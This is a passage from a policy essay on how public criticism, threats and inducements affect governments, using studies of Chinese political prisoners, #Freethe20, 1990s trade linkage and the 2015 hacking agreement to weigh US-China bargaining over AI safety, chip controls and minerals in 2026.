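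But leaders can also gain at home by defying a foreign rival. In 2014 the American senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, a jailed dissident who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Liu stayed in prison, and according to an essay in Public Seminar, some people in China responded to the proposal by suggesting "Snowden Street" as the new address of the American embassy in Beijing, after the man who had leaked American intelligence secrets.

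In the acceptance condition, criticism raises both R, the cost of refusing, and F, the face cost of agreeing. Suppose a government is about to adopt a rule on testing AI models because the left side of its condition, which includes R, is 6 and the right side, which includes F, is 5. If a rival's criticism adds 3 to R and 1 to F, the totals become 9 and 6, and the case for the rule is stronger. If it adds 1 to R and 3 to F, the totals become 7 and 8, and the government drops a rule it would have adopted without the criticism. Theory alone doesn't show which increase is larger, and the best evidence comes from research on human rights.

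### Political prisoners in China

In September 1993, nine days before the vote on Beijing's bid to host the 2000 Olympics, China released its most famous dissident, Wei Jingsheng, six months before his sentence ended. Many people credited foreign pressure. Yet years of campaigning did not free Liu Xiaobo, who died in custody in 2017. Since single cases can support either view of whether such pressure works, *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2021) compares a large number of cases from 1994 to 2017.

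He used a database kept by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which listed almost 8,800 prisoners by April 2017. He counted a case as having international publicity if it appeared in at least one Amnesty International urgent appeal, *New York Times* article or annual US State Department report on human rights in China. The records on releases before trial were good enough to use only from 2008 and gave him 1,874 detainees. The records on releases after sentencing were usable from 1994 and gave him 789 prisoners.

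The authorities were about 70 percent more likely to release a detainee before sentencing if the case had received publicity. They released roughly 18 in every 100 detainees whose cases were publicized and 11 in every 100 whose cases were not, a difference of 7.4 percentage points. After sentencing, publicity made no difference to the chance of early release.

Gruffydd-Jones explains this by how much each prisoner matters to the government. Local police in China often detain people without orders from Beijing, and some of those people pose little threat. In 2010 the authorities detained Tagyal, a Tibetan writer who had criticised the official response to an earthquake, and released him on bail three months later, after foreign press coverage and an Amnesty appeal. Another Tibetan writer, Shokjang, protested in 2015 against the presence of Chinese security forces in Tibet. Amnesty took up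 his case at once, but he served his full three-year sentence. Gruffydd-Jones concludes that the government gives way to publicity only when it has little to lose by doing so.

This would also explain why publicity stops working after the trial. Suppose publicity makes holding a prisoner 3 units more harmful to the government, and makes releasing him 1 unit more harmful because the government loses face. The government will then free anyone whose release would harm it by less than 2 units in other ways. It does so before trial, so the prisoners who reach court are those for whom that harm is more than 2 units, and repeating the same criticism will not free them. The government has also already refused in public, which makes giving way later more embarrassing.

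Prisoners who received publicity before trial but still went to court got sentences more than a year and a half longer than others. Gruffydd-Jones takes this as a sign that publicity had already freed the less important detainees, leaving the serious cases. But the courts may have punished some prisoners for the attention they had attracted, and the sentence lengths alone cannot rule that out.

The study is observational, so the main worry is that journalists and campaigners may have picked cases in which release was already likely. They strongly favoured democracy and human rights activists and paid far less attention to Tibetans and members of the Falun Gong religious group. Gruffydd-Jones controlled for such differences and matched prisoners with similar backgrounds, which raised the estimated effect to about 11 to 17 percentage points. He also looked at prisoners profiled by China Human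 Rights Defenders, a much less famous organisation that chose cases on broadly similar grounds. The authorities were no more likely to release these prisoners, which suggests that Amnesty's reach mattered and not just its choice of cases.

These checks help, but the study is still observational, and it cannot separate the effects of public and private pressure. Gruffydd-Jones notes that American diplomats had almost certainly also privately raised the cases of prisoners who appeared in the State Department's reports, so private requests may explain part of the result. The same problem affects any judgement of #Freethe20, the American campaign for twenty female political prisoners.

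If Chinese leaders resist foreign criticism because they fear losing face before their own public, publicity should backfire most when Chinese media have covered the case. Gruffydd-Jones found no such pattern. He did find that being named by the State Department helped sentenced prisoners in earlier years but hindered them in later ones, while attention from Amnesty and the *New York Times* made little difference throughout. He suggests that a stronger China may now refuse in order to show Washington that it can, but he is tentative about the trend because the quality of the records also changed over the period. If he is right, yielding to criticism from the American government brings its own loss of face, which China may largely avoid when the criticism comes from a friendly state or from other members of the United Nations.

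### Improving one thing and worsening another

A government under criticism can also concede something other than what its critics asked for. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton recorded whether Amnesty, the Western news magazines *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, or the UN Commission on Human Rights criticised each of 145 countries in a given year between 1975 and 2000, and how that country behaved the next year. She measured political rights, such as fair elections, separately from what she calls political terror, which includes killings, torture and disappearances.

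She argues that criticised governments often improved political rights while terror continued or grew. The effects are modest. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise of 0.047 in a country's torture score, on a scale from 0 to 2, so a country criticised by all three sources would score about 0.14 higher than one criticised by none. In her main results, the improvement in political rights was too small to distinguish from chance, although it was clearer three years after the criticism.

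Hafner-Burton gives two explanations. Some governments can change a law more easily than they can control their police or armed groups. Others deliberately make the easy legal change and use violence to cancel its effect. Nigeria's military ruler Sani Abacha, under heavy foreign criticism in the 1990s, held local elections while his forces terrorised citizens to keep them from voting. His elected successor, Olusegun Obasanjo, had some intention of reforming but could not stop ethnic and local fighting.

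She warns that causes are hard to establish. Critics may speak up just as a country is getting worse, and terror might have risen even further without their criticism. *Shame on You* (Franklin 2008) reports a more favourable result. It examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latican American countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that criticism led governments to repress later challenges less. *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights* (Kinzelbach and Lehmann 2015) advises critics to consider how vulnerable the target is and what arguments it can make in reply. A government that depends on its critics for aid or trade has more reason to listen, but neither China nor the United States depends on the other in this way on AI.

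The pattern Hafner-Burton describes could easily appear in AI. A government whose laboratories attract criticism could publish testing rules for commercial chatbots but not for its military systems, or issue good rules that its companies ignore. A critic who judged success by the number of new regulations would count either response as a success.

### How Chinese citizens react to American criticism

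Authoritarian governments can choose how much foreign criticism their citizens hear. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011 and found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported 228 of them. Many of those were obscure enough that few Chinese readers would otherwise have known about them.

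The *People's Daily* was up to 118 percent more likely to report American pressure than pressure from other Western countries, and it rarely reported criticism from outside the West. When Turkish ministers described China's 2009 crackdown in Urumqi as genocide, Chinese state media did not report it. In the four weeks after a clash between China and the United States, the newspaper carried about five times as much American criticism as in other periods. It preferred general complaints and published only 0.4 percent of the criticism that revealed specific abuses.

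Gruffydd-Jones then tested whether American criticism might help the Chinese government. In February 2016 he surveyed 1,200 Chinese people online about women's rights, a subject he could raise without putting them at risk. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and called on the Chinese government to improve them. Another read the same words attributed to an African Union spokeswoman, and a control group read nothing. He asked all three groups whether women's rights in China were good enough.

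American criticism made people more satisfied with their government's record. Complaints about women's rights were around 6.6 percentage points lower than in the control group, and willingness to sign a petition for improvements was around 7.7 points lower. The African Union's criticism had no effect. The American effect was stronger among people with more national pride, which fits the view that they were defending their country against a rival and had stopped thinking much about women.

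Late in the survey, he told the people who had read either criticism that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government, not the Chinese people, and the effect of the American criticism disappeared. This is encouraging for critics, but he did not assign the extra sentence at random, and people may answer differently when asked the same question twice. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions to a couple of sentences on one fairly safe topic, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts or would extend to AI, on which most people probably have weaker opinions.

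*When Is the Pen Truly Mighty* (Hendrix and Wong 2012) argues that autocracies respond to foreign criticism more than democracies do, because people in autocracies have few domestic sources of information about abuses. The newspaper evidence weakens this argument for China, where the state mostly passes on the criticism least likely to hurt it.

The survey and the prisoner study are compatible because the first measured public reaction and the second government decisions. Chinese citizens rallied when an American criticised their country, so a leader could gain something at home by defying Washington. But the decisions on prisoners show no sign that leaders were responding to this opportunity. The popular account of backlash is therefore reasonably well supported on how the public reacts, but much less so on what governments do as a result.

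Gruffydd-Jones did not test how Americans react to Chinese criticism. But the tendency he relies on, that people defend groups they belong to, is not unique to China, and some of the evidence for it comes from studies of American partisans. So Chinese criticism of American AI policy could well make Americans like the policy more.

### Accusations over AI models in 2026

The main public quarrel over AI models in 2026 concerned distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a typical example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers in many countries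 do it. It appeals to Chinese developers partly because it lets them do more with limited computing power, which also weakens American chip restrictions.

American officials had been complaining in public since at least the spring, when Kratsios accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI. They also raised the subject privately at meetings in Chengdu in July, where US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. According to an American official cited by NDTV, it also said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment.

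Washington publicly accused Chinese developers again in September, when several American agencies issued a joint advisory, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The advisory named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. It accused them of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale", according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

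Beijing responded twice on 9 September. The foreign ministry's response was mild. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she had not read the reports, asked Washington not to make unfounded accusations and called for more cooperation on AI.

The commerce ministry was much harsher. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the charges groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A spokesperson said the complaint was a double standard, because American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that its real purpose was to protect an American monopoly in computing power and data. The spokesperson also said this monopoly kept other countries from sharing in the benefits of AI. This last claim is an attempt to mobilise third parties, since many governments that have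 no view on distillation do want access to cheap models.

The ministry said China was still willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" and mentioned that the two presidents had already agreed to an AI dialogue, more than two weeks before the White House published the terms. The trade teams discussed AI in New York later that month. The accusations therefore did not prevent talks, although a common objection to public criticism is that it will.

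The charge that Chinese models are dangerous is closer to AI safety, but Washington has said less about it in public. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead and that this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. He made no request that Beijing could have accepted.

No available evidence shows that Chinese developers changed their conduct after any of this. The Reuters investigation, which drew on more than 300 documents, found that distillation had spread into ordinary industrial use with encouragement from Beijing. But its dated examples come from before the September advisory, so they illustrate the American complaint without showing whether it worked. A company that stopped copying American models might also not announce it, because doing so would amount to admitting the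 copying.

China's criticism of American policy has done no better. Two months after the commerce ministry complained of a monopoly over computing power, Washington issued the chip restrictions that preceded the Shenzhen meeting. They also covered data centres outside China where Chinese entities can rent computing power. The restrictions were certainly not a concession, but they do not show that the criticism backfired, because Washington had its own reasons for issuing them.

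The Chengdu meetings allow a rough comparison between private and public criticism of the same conduct. In private, Chinese officials reportedly said they might act against theft. The commerce ministry said publicly that the accusations had no legal basis, as one would expect if public criticism makes it harder to give ground without losing face. But the private offer is known from one American official's account and may have been politeness, and the two statements came from different parts of the Chinese government. The meetings also followed public accusations in the spring, so they cannot show how Beijing would have responded to a complaint kept private from the start.

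### Criticising before a position hardens

The prisoner study suggests that criticism is most likely to work before a government has committed itself. Applying this to AI is an inference from human rights cases that nobody has tested. The closest AI equivalent to a detainee awaiting trial would be a practice that a company or local authority had adopted without instructions from the central government, and that no minister had yet defended. An example might be a laboratory releasing a powerful model without testing whether it could help with biological weapons. Beijing could correct the laboratory and present the correction as its own regulation at work.

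Timing may matter less than this suggests. If publicity fails after sentencing only because the remaining prisoners are the ones the government most wants to keep, then pressing early for a concession it strongly opposes would not help, and the advice should be to ask for concessions it minds less. If publicity fails partly because the government has already refused in public, acting early helps in itself. Gruffydd-Jones mentions both reasons, but his data do not show how much each contributes. A court also passes sentence on a particular day, whereas an AI policy hardens gradually, so observers may be tempted to decide that a position had hardened only after criticism has failed to change it.

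Based on the survey, Gruffydd-Jones recommends that criticism target specific abuses and individual leaders, and that it come from neutral countries where possible. For AI, that would mean naming the model and publishing the test it failed, without suggesting that Chinese technology is dangerous in general. A specific charge is easier for a government to act on and harder for its newspapers to portray as an insult to the nation.

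By September, distillation was a poor target for public criticism. Chinese officials had defended it to the Americans in Chengdu two months earlier, and giving it up would have left Chinese developers with one fewer way around the shortage of advanced chips.

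## Threats and inducements joined to talks

In September 2015 the US State Department began #Freethe20, a campaign that publicly named female political prisoners and urged governments to release them. It featured twenty women in thirteen countries, three of them in China. Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the United Nations, introduced them one at a time in the weeks before world leaders gathered in New York, and her staff displayed their portraits in the windows of the American mission. One of the twenty was an unnamed prisoner in North Korea. Within three years, governments had released 17 of the other 19.

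Myrick and Weinstein interviewed American officials about the campaign and concluded that the publicity mainly influenced the US government. It pushed officials in Washington to decide what they were willing to offer, and private bargaining then secured the releases.

### The evidence that #Freethe20 worked

Governments eventually release many political prisoners, so the 17 releases need a comparison group. Myrick and Weinstein first looked at women whom the State Department had considered for the campaign but left out. Their online appendix lists 21, of whom seven were already free when the campaign began. Four of the other 14 were free three years later. So 89 percent of the named women were released, compared with 29 percent of the women left out who were still in prison when the campaign began.

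The odds of release were 17 to 2 for the women in the campaign and 4 to 10 for the others, a ratio of about 21. If officials had drawn the 19 names at random from these 33 women, and the campaign had made no difference, a result this favourable would turn up about once in 2,000 draws. This simple calculation from the published list treats each release as a separate event, but the three Ethiopian women in the campaign all belonged to opposition parties, so one decision in Addis Ababa may have helped all of them.

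Officials did not choose the names at random. Some embassies objected to having their host countries featured, and Myrick and Weinstein think that Washington probably left out two women in Bahrain because the American military relies on bases there. The campaign may therefore have favoured countries where the United States had less to lose by applying pressure. But the featured countries were, if anything, slightly more powerful on average than those on the longer list, so officials did not simply choose weak ones. The officials also denied having chosen easy cases, though they would probably have said so either way.

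To deal with this problem, the second comparison used women imprisoned at the same time in the countries the campaign targeted. Myrick and Weinstein found them in Amnesty International's urgent appeals and counted only detentions of more than two months. This removes differences between countries, although officials could still have chosen prisoners who were more likely to be released within each one. Statistical models of whether and how soon a woman was released also supported the conclusion that the campaign was highly effective.

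However, the women counted as released left custody on very different terms. Bui Thi Minh Hang, a Vietnamese activist, left prison in February 2017 at the end of a three-year sentence, so the campaign may not have shortened her time there at all. Russia handed over the Ukrainian pilot Nadiya Savchenko in 2016 in exchange for two Russians whom Ukraine had captured. The Chinese lawyer Wang Yu got bail that summer, then renounced foreign support in a video. Some of the women left out were also beyond the reach of diplomacy. Razan Zeitouneh, a Syrian lawyer, had disappeared from a rebel-held suburb of Damascus, and suspicion fell on one of the rebel groups, so pressure on the Syrian government could not have freed her. The campaign probably helped, but by less than the raw gap suggests.

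### Breaking a deadlock in Washington

If #Freethe20 had worked by shaming governments, it should have damaged their reputations or prompted other foreign actors to join in. Myrick and Weinstein found little sign of either effect in their interviews or in media coverage of the women.

Their explanation is that American diplomats want many things from a host government, such as military access, trade and votes at the UN. An official who works on human rights may want to raise a prisoner's case, but a colleague negotiating an arms sale would rather not. Officials call these other interests "competing equities", and as long as nobody senior chooses between them, the prisoner's case makes no progress. Once an ambassador to the UN has displayed the prisoner's picture in a window, doing nothing becomes embarrassing for the US government too. The human rights official can then ask for an inducement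 that was previously unavailable. In Egypt, officials overcame this kind of internal resistance to feature the student activist Sanaa Seif.

A side payment, S, helps meet the acceptance condition only if someone is authorised to offer it. The #Freethe20 campaign seems to have worked more by increasing the S that Washington would offer than by making refusal more damaging for foreign governments.

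Azerbaijan offers a possible example of such an inducement. Its president, Ilham Aliyev, valued his access to Washington, and the United States was due to host a summit on nuclear security in spring 2016. Azerbaijan released the activist Leyla Yunus in December 2015. In March, shortly before travelling to the summit, Aliyev pardoned almost 150 other prisoners, and in May a court freed Khadija Ismayilova, an investigative journalist who had reported on his family's business interests. The timing is consistent with a bargain over access and standing but does not prove there was one.

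In Vietnam the United States had even more to offer. Hanoi was negotiating a large trade agreement with Washington and wanted an end to the American embargo on lethal weapons. In September 2015 it released the blogger Ta Phong Tan, about six years before her sentence was due to end, and she flew straight to the United States. Her release came within weeks of the campaign's launch, but Secretary of State John Kerry had visited Vietnam in early August, and Myrick and Weinstein acknowledge that he may have raised her case then. If he did, the private bargaining came before the publicity. Their results hold when they exclude the Vietnamese cases.

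These bargains had modest terms. The prisoner's government released one person, outsiders could verify the release, and the government didn't have to admit that it had traded her for anything. A demand that a rival change how it governs is much harder to meet, and the United States had made such a demand of China two decades earlier.

### China's trade status, 1993–94

Linkage means making movement on one issue depend on another. The United States used it with China over most-favoured-nation status, which entitled a country to the fairly low tariffs that the United States charged most of its trading partners. China's status came up for renewal every year. When President Bill Clinton renewed it in May 1993, he attached conditions to the next renewal. The Los Angeles Times (1993) described this as the first time Washington had done so.

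*Executive Order 12850* (The American Presidency Project) allowed the secretary of state to recommend renewal only if it would promote free emigration and China was complying with an agreement on prison labour. He also had to decide whether China had made "overall, significant progress" in five other areas: respect for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the release of political prisoners and an account of those still held, humane treatment in prison, protection of Tibet's heritage, and permission for foreign radio and television broadcasts. He had to report by 3 June 1994.

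A week before that deadline, Clinton told reporters that China had not made the progress he had asked for, but that he would renew its status anyway and stop tying it to human rights (Clinton, 1994, *The President's News Conference*). He kept the sanctions imposed after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

Accounts differ on how much the threat achieved. *Engaging a State that Resists Sanctions Pressure*, a study of the episode, finds that China had not made the progress demanded, and CNAS (2026) judges that Beijing largely ignored the conditions. Clinton, however, said that China had resolved every outstanding emigration case, agreed on a process for disputes over prison labour, freed some prominent dissidents and supplied information about Tibetan prisoners for the first time. His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, said that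 linkage had brought progress but had "taken us as far as it could take us" (The American Presidency Project, 1994). Both men had a reason to make the policy sound better than it was, but their examples are specific and most are small. Meanwhile, China was still arresting critics. In early 1994 police again detained Wei Jingsheng, the dissident they had freed before the Olympic vote, after he met a senior American official.

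This mixture of small concessions and broad refusal is what one would expect if Beijing doubted the threat. Suppose losing its trade status would have meant a loss of 20 units for China, and Beijing put the chance of that at 0.3. Its expected loss is then 6. If meeting every condition would mean a loss of 11, including the loss of face, refusing is better. But if freeing a few dissidents means a loss of 1 and lowers the chance of losing the status to 0.2, it is worth doing, because the expected loss from the threat falls by 2. Beijing's best policy is then to concede just enough to give an American president an excuse to back down.

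Beijing had good reason to doubt that Clinton would carry out his threat. By his own figures, American exports to China supported more than 150,000 jobs, so carrying it out would also have hurt Americans. He had also set the conditions by executive order, which, as Dui Hua, an American group that advocates for prisoners in China, points out, constrains a president less than a law does. The only penalty for failing to meet the conditions was enormous. Some human rights advocates had suggested sanctions on only part of the economy, which would have been easier to impose.

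Asked why China was moving slowly, Clinton stressed its concern with saving face. He said that a great power would be reluctant to take even the right steps if each one looked like a response to American pressure. He added that no other country had joined the policy. An annual public deadline made it harder for China to save face, because anything it did in the spring looked like a concession to secure renewal in June.

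A. Cooper Drury and Yitan Li (2006), in *U.S. Economic Sanctions Threats Against China*, found that open threats over trade status made China less accommodating on human rights. This agrees with Clinton's explanation and is stronger evidence than the recollections of a president defending a retreat. But the direction of causation is uncertain, since American politicians tend to threaten China most loudly when it is already being uncooperative. The finding also concerns only open threats on a subject that Beijing regarded as its own affair, so it does not show that China resists every kind of threat.

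### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In 2015 the United States combined threats with talks to get a promise from China about hacking. That promise is probably the nearest precedent for an agreement on AI.

The United States built up pressure on China gradually, starting in May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with breaking into the networks of American companies and a trade union. Nobody expected the officers to stand trial, but the indictment showed Beijing how precisely American investigators could trace an attack. China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order that let the Treasury sanction foreigners, including Chinese companies, for malicious cyber activity. An article in Lawfare argued that extensive sanctions on China would be unwise but that limited ones, tied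 to particular conduct, might change its behaviour at an acceptable cost. In late August, with Xi due to make his first state visit to Washington that autumn, the American press reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

China sent Meng Jianzhu, the senior Communist Party official in charge of domestic security, to Washington for several days of private talks. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies.

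The promise was easier to give because it was narrow and did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year the American government had discovered that hackers, whom officials suspected of working for China, had stolen the personnel records of more than 20 million people. A repeat of that theft would not have broken the agreement. The United States gave up almost nothing, because it maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies anyway, and China did not have to admit that it had ever done so. Because the promise applied equally to both countries, Xi could present it at home as an agreement between equals.

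Refusing would have brought sanctions, probably around the time of Xi's state visit, while agreeing gave him the dignified visit he wanted. Obama could plausibly impose sanctions on a few companies, but he could not plausibly end normal trade with China.

Chinese hacking of companies then appeared to fall. In *Red Line Drawn*, the security company FireEye (2016) tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. Their known break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

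The agreement cannot explain the whole decline, since FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. Xi was then reorganising the military and tightening control over its hackers, and his anti-corruption campaign threatened officers who sold stolen secrets on the side. Repeated public exposure may also have made careless hacking less attractive. Some of the decline may not have been real, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, and the remaining groups were becoming harder to detect. American pressure could still deserve some credit under several of these explanations, since the indictments came at about the time the decline began, but the signed promise deserves less.

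China's compliance with the 2015 agreement did not last, according to the American government. In late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said publicly that China was breaking it. The Justice Department then charged two Chinese men with stealing data through companies that managed other firms' computer systems, and said that this violated the agreement. China denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to protect by complying. The United States also had more reason to publicise its complaints, though this does not make them false.

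The agreement provided for no inspectors or penalties. It relied on each government to detect the other's violations, which is possible when hacking victims can find intruders in their own networks. If China broke a promise to test its AI models before release, American companies would find no such evidence in their networks.

### Chip controls as something to trade

Control over advanced chips gives the United States much stronger leverage over Chinese AI than anything it used in 2015, because Chinese developers want more computing power and the best chips depend on American technology. On 16 November 2026, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued restrictions that cover chips Chinese companies use but do not own.

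American rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not clearly cover renting, so these companies had been able to rent such chips in data centres abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules. A new rule requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this amount equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. That is far fewer than a large training run uses, so the rule affects much more than the most powerful models.

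The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner later rents them to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and a refusal to disclose this counts as a warning sign. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licences too.

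A state can bargain with a restriction only if it is prepared to lift the restriction and tells the other side what would be enough. The November rule offers no such terms. Its criteria concern who a customer is and how much computing it can use, so a Chinese laboratory cannot satisfy them by testing its models more carefully. Some parts of the rule would still be useful to a negotiator. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will consider licence applications case by case, so it could approve some and hold back others. The department is also accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could revise it afterwards.

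The administration may find it hard to use that leeway. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Bessent leads both the Treasury and the AI talks with China, so he is well placed to offer changes to the rule in exchange for progress in the talks. But AsiaOne reported that he had aired differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, and afterwards told CNBC that everyone was following Trump's instructions. If one department can tighten a restriction while another is offering to loosen it, Beijing has little reason to make concessions in return.

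Chip offers are also limited by how much China wants the chips. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best one that China could buy under licence, but that Chinese customers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. These scarce orders suggest that offering more H200 licences would win little from China. Alternatively, Beijing may want the chips but be holding back orders to protect Chinese manufacturers and avoid looking dependent. In either case, China would value access to better chips more, but that is also what Washington least wants to give.

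### China's minerals

Beijing can also apply pressure through export controls. In December 2024 it retaliated against American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American government estimates that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, which faces stricter export reviews. Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

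After Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in late 2025, China suspended the ban for a year. On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, it extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027. A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The short extension also preserves the threat of a renewed ban. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and may not sell to the American military.

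This is more open pressure than China has usually applied. *Just Do It* (2024), a study of Chinese sanctions, describes cases in which Beijing gave no warning and did not explain which act it was punishing. Beijing officially called two sets of sanctions pest control and denied having imposed any on Lithuania or Mongolia. It openly threatened American companies over arms sales to Taiwan but sometimes did not follow through. A target can give way to an unacknowledged sanction without much embarrassment, but it may have to guess what would end the sanction. The minerals ban lists the goods it covers and its suspension has a set date, so American negotiators can see what they stand to lose.

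China has used mineral supplies as leverage against American trade and chip restrictions, but has not publicly tied them to AI safety. If Washington relaxes a chip control in return for secure supplies of gallium, however, it can't offer the same concession for a promise on testing models. Negotiators will be tempted to choose the minerals, because American manufacturers and the Pentagon notice a gallium shortage right away, whereas the benefits of better model testing are spread thinly and may never be visible.

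The trade disputes that can hold up AI talks worsened in November. China's commerce ministry said the November chip rule violated understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. Chinese officials could retaliate against either decision by canceling an AI meeting, which would do very little harm to China's economy.

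### Should Washington trade chip access for safety commitments?

The best argument for a trade is that China wants computing power more than anything else American AI negotiators could offer. In the first section's example, a government refused a commitment because it valued the benefits at 3 units and the drawbacks at 6. If Beijing weighed a commitment the same way, chip access worth 4 units to it would raise the benefits to 7, and it would accept.

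Washington's leverage may also be shrinking. If Chinese companies learn to make good chips, permission to buy American ones will lose its value, and the United States will have traded it for nothing. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, which would leave plenty of time. He could be wrong, and he has an interest in making this claim, which supports the policy he defends.

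China may be willing to discuss AI limits only because the United States is ahead, since the country behind has more to gain from its rival's restraint. If Washington sells chips in exchange for a commitment and those chips let Chinese laboratories catch up, Beijing could value American restraint less and so have less reason to keep the commitment. Better chips would also make Chinese models more capable, so a broken promise would do more damage.

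The bargain would also require the United States to deliver chips up front in exchange for years of good behaviour. It could not recover the chips once they arrived in China, but China could stop honouring its promise about how it uses them at any time. Beijing might also learn to withhold safety measures it would have adopted anyway until Washington offered something in return.

These objections are much stronger against selling chips than against renting out computing power. A data centre in Malaysia can stop serving a Chinese customer when the contract ends, or sooner if the contract allows, and the customer keeps no hardware. The operator also knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long. Washington could therefore use the rule it wrote to block rented computing to allow it in small amounts, with each renewal depending on whether China had kept its side of the bargain.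 Renting would not remove the problem entirely, because a customer can train a model on rented chips and keep the finished model, which no licence condition can recover.

The kind of promise sought matters as much as the inducement offered. The 1993 conditions required China to make significant progress across much of its political system, while the 2015 agreement required it to stop doing one thing. An AI bargain modelled on the 2015 agreement might give a Chinese laboratory a year of rented computing in return for running agreed tests before it releases a model and sharing the results. A general promise to develop AI safely would repeat the mistake of 1993. The two governments would argue about whether there had been enough progress, and the United States would have to decide under pressure from companies that wanted to sell to China.

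American politics would make even a careful deal hard to sustain. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling they would try to force stricter controls on high-end AI chips. Beijing would have to discount any promise of access that Congress might soon withdraw, just as it once discounted Clinton's threat to end normal trade. Providing computing on short contracts reduces this risk for China as well, because it would receive the benefit before making many difficult changes.

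On balance, offering China rented computing power in exchange for narrow, checkable steps looks better than selling it more advanced chips, though nobody has tried either. The rental offer also depends on China valuing computing power under foreign supervision, and China may prefer to do without it.

### Publicity aimed at one's own government

Myrick and Weinstein's account of #Freethe20 suggests that if disagreement at home prevents a government from making an offer, campaigners can do more by pressing that government than by condemning its rival.

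The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was a public campaign aimed at its organisers' own government. The parallel with #Freethe20 is an inference, and no published evidence shows that the letter changed what American negotiators could offer. Washington proposed an incident channel to China about two months later, but the timing proves little because the trade talks were already progressing independently. One important difference is that officials ran #Freethe20 from inside the government and could use the attention immediately in their own meetings, whereas a public letter depends on an official choosing to use it.

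Publicity can also break a deadlock in favour of threats. The Vanguard USA reported that the November chip rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Washington had been divided over the rule, and the scandal may have helped the rule's supporters win. A week after the department issued the rule, Trump helped Huang get his job back, according to The Straits Times. Publicity can strengthen whichever officials are ready to use it first, and they may not be the ones who want a deal with China.

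A domestic campaign for restraint also weakens the American bargaining position. If Chinese officials read the campaign's letters and conclude that public pressure will slow American laboratories anyway, they have less reason to offer anything in return for a promise to slow down. Campaigners could limit this effect by asking their government to seek matching commitments from China, so that their success would depend partly on what Beijing did. American negotiators could also cite this request in private to argue that the public at home would accept a limit if China accepted it too.

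## Pressure from international forums and concern for status

If the United States alone asks China to accept a limit on AI, agreeing can look like obeying a rival. If a hundred governments have already accepted the limit, including some of China's friends, Beijing can sign as one of many and claim to have helped write the text. Refusing also becomes harder, because Beijing would have to justify it to countries whose votes and trade it wants. In the acceptance condition, a forum can lower F, the loss of face from agreeing, and raise R, the penalty for refusing.

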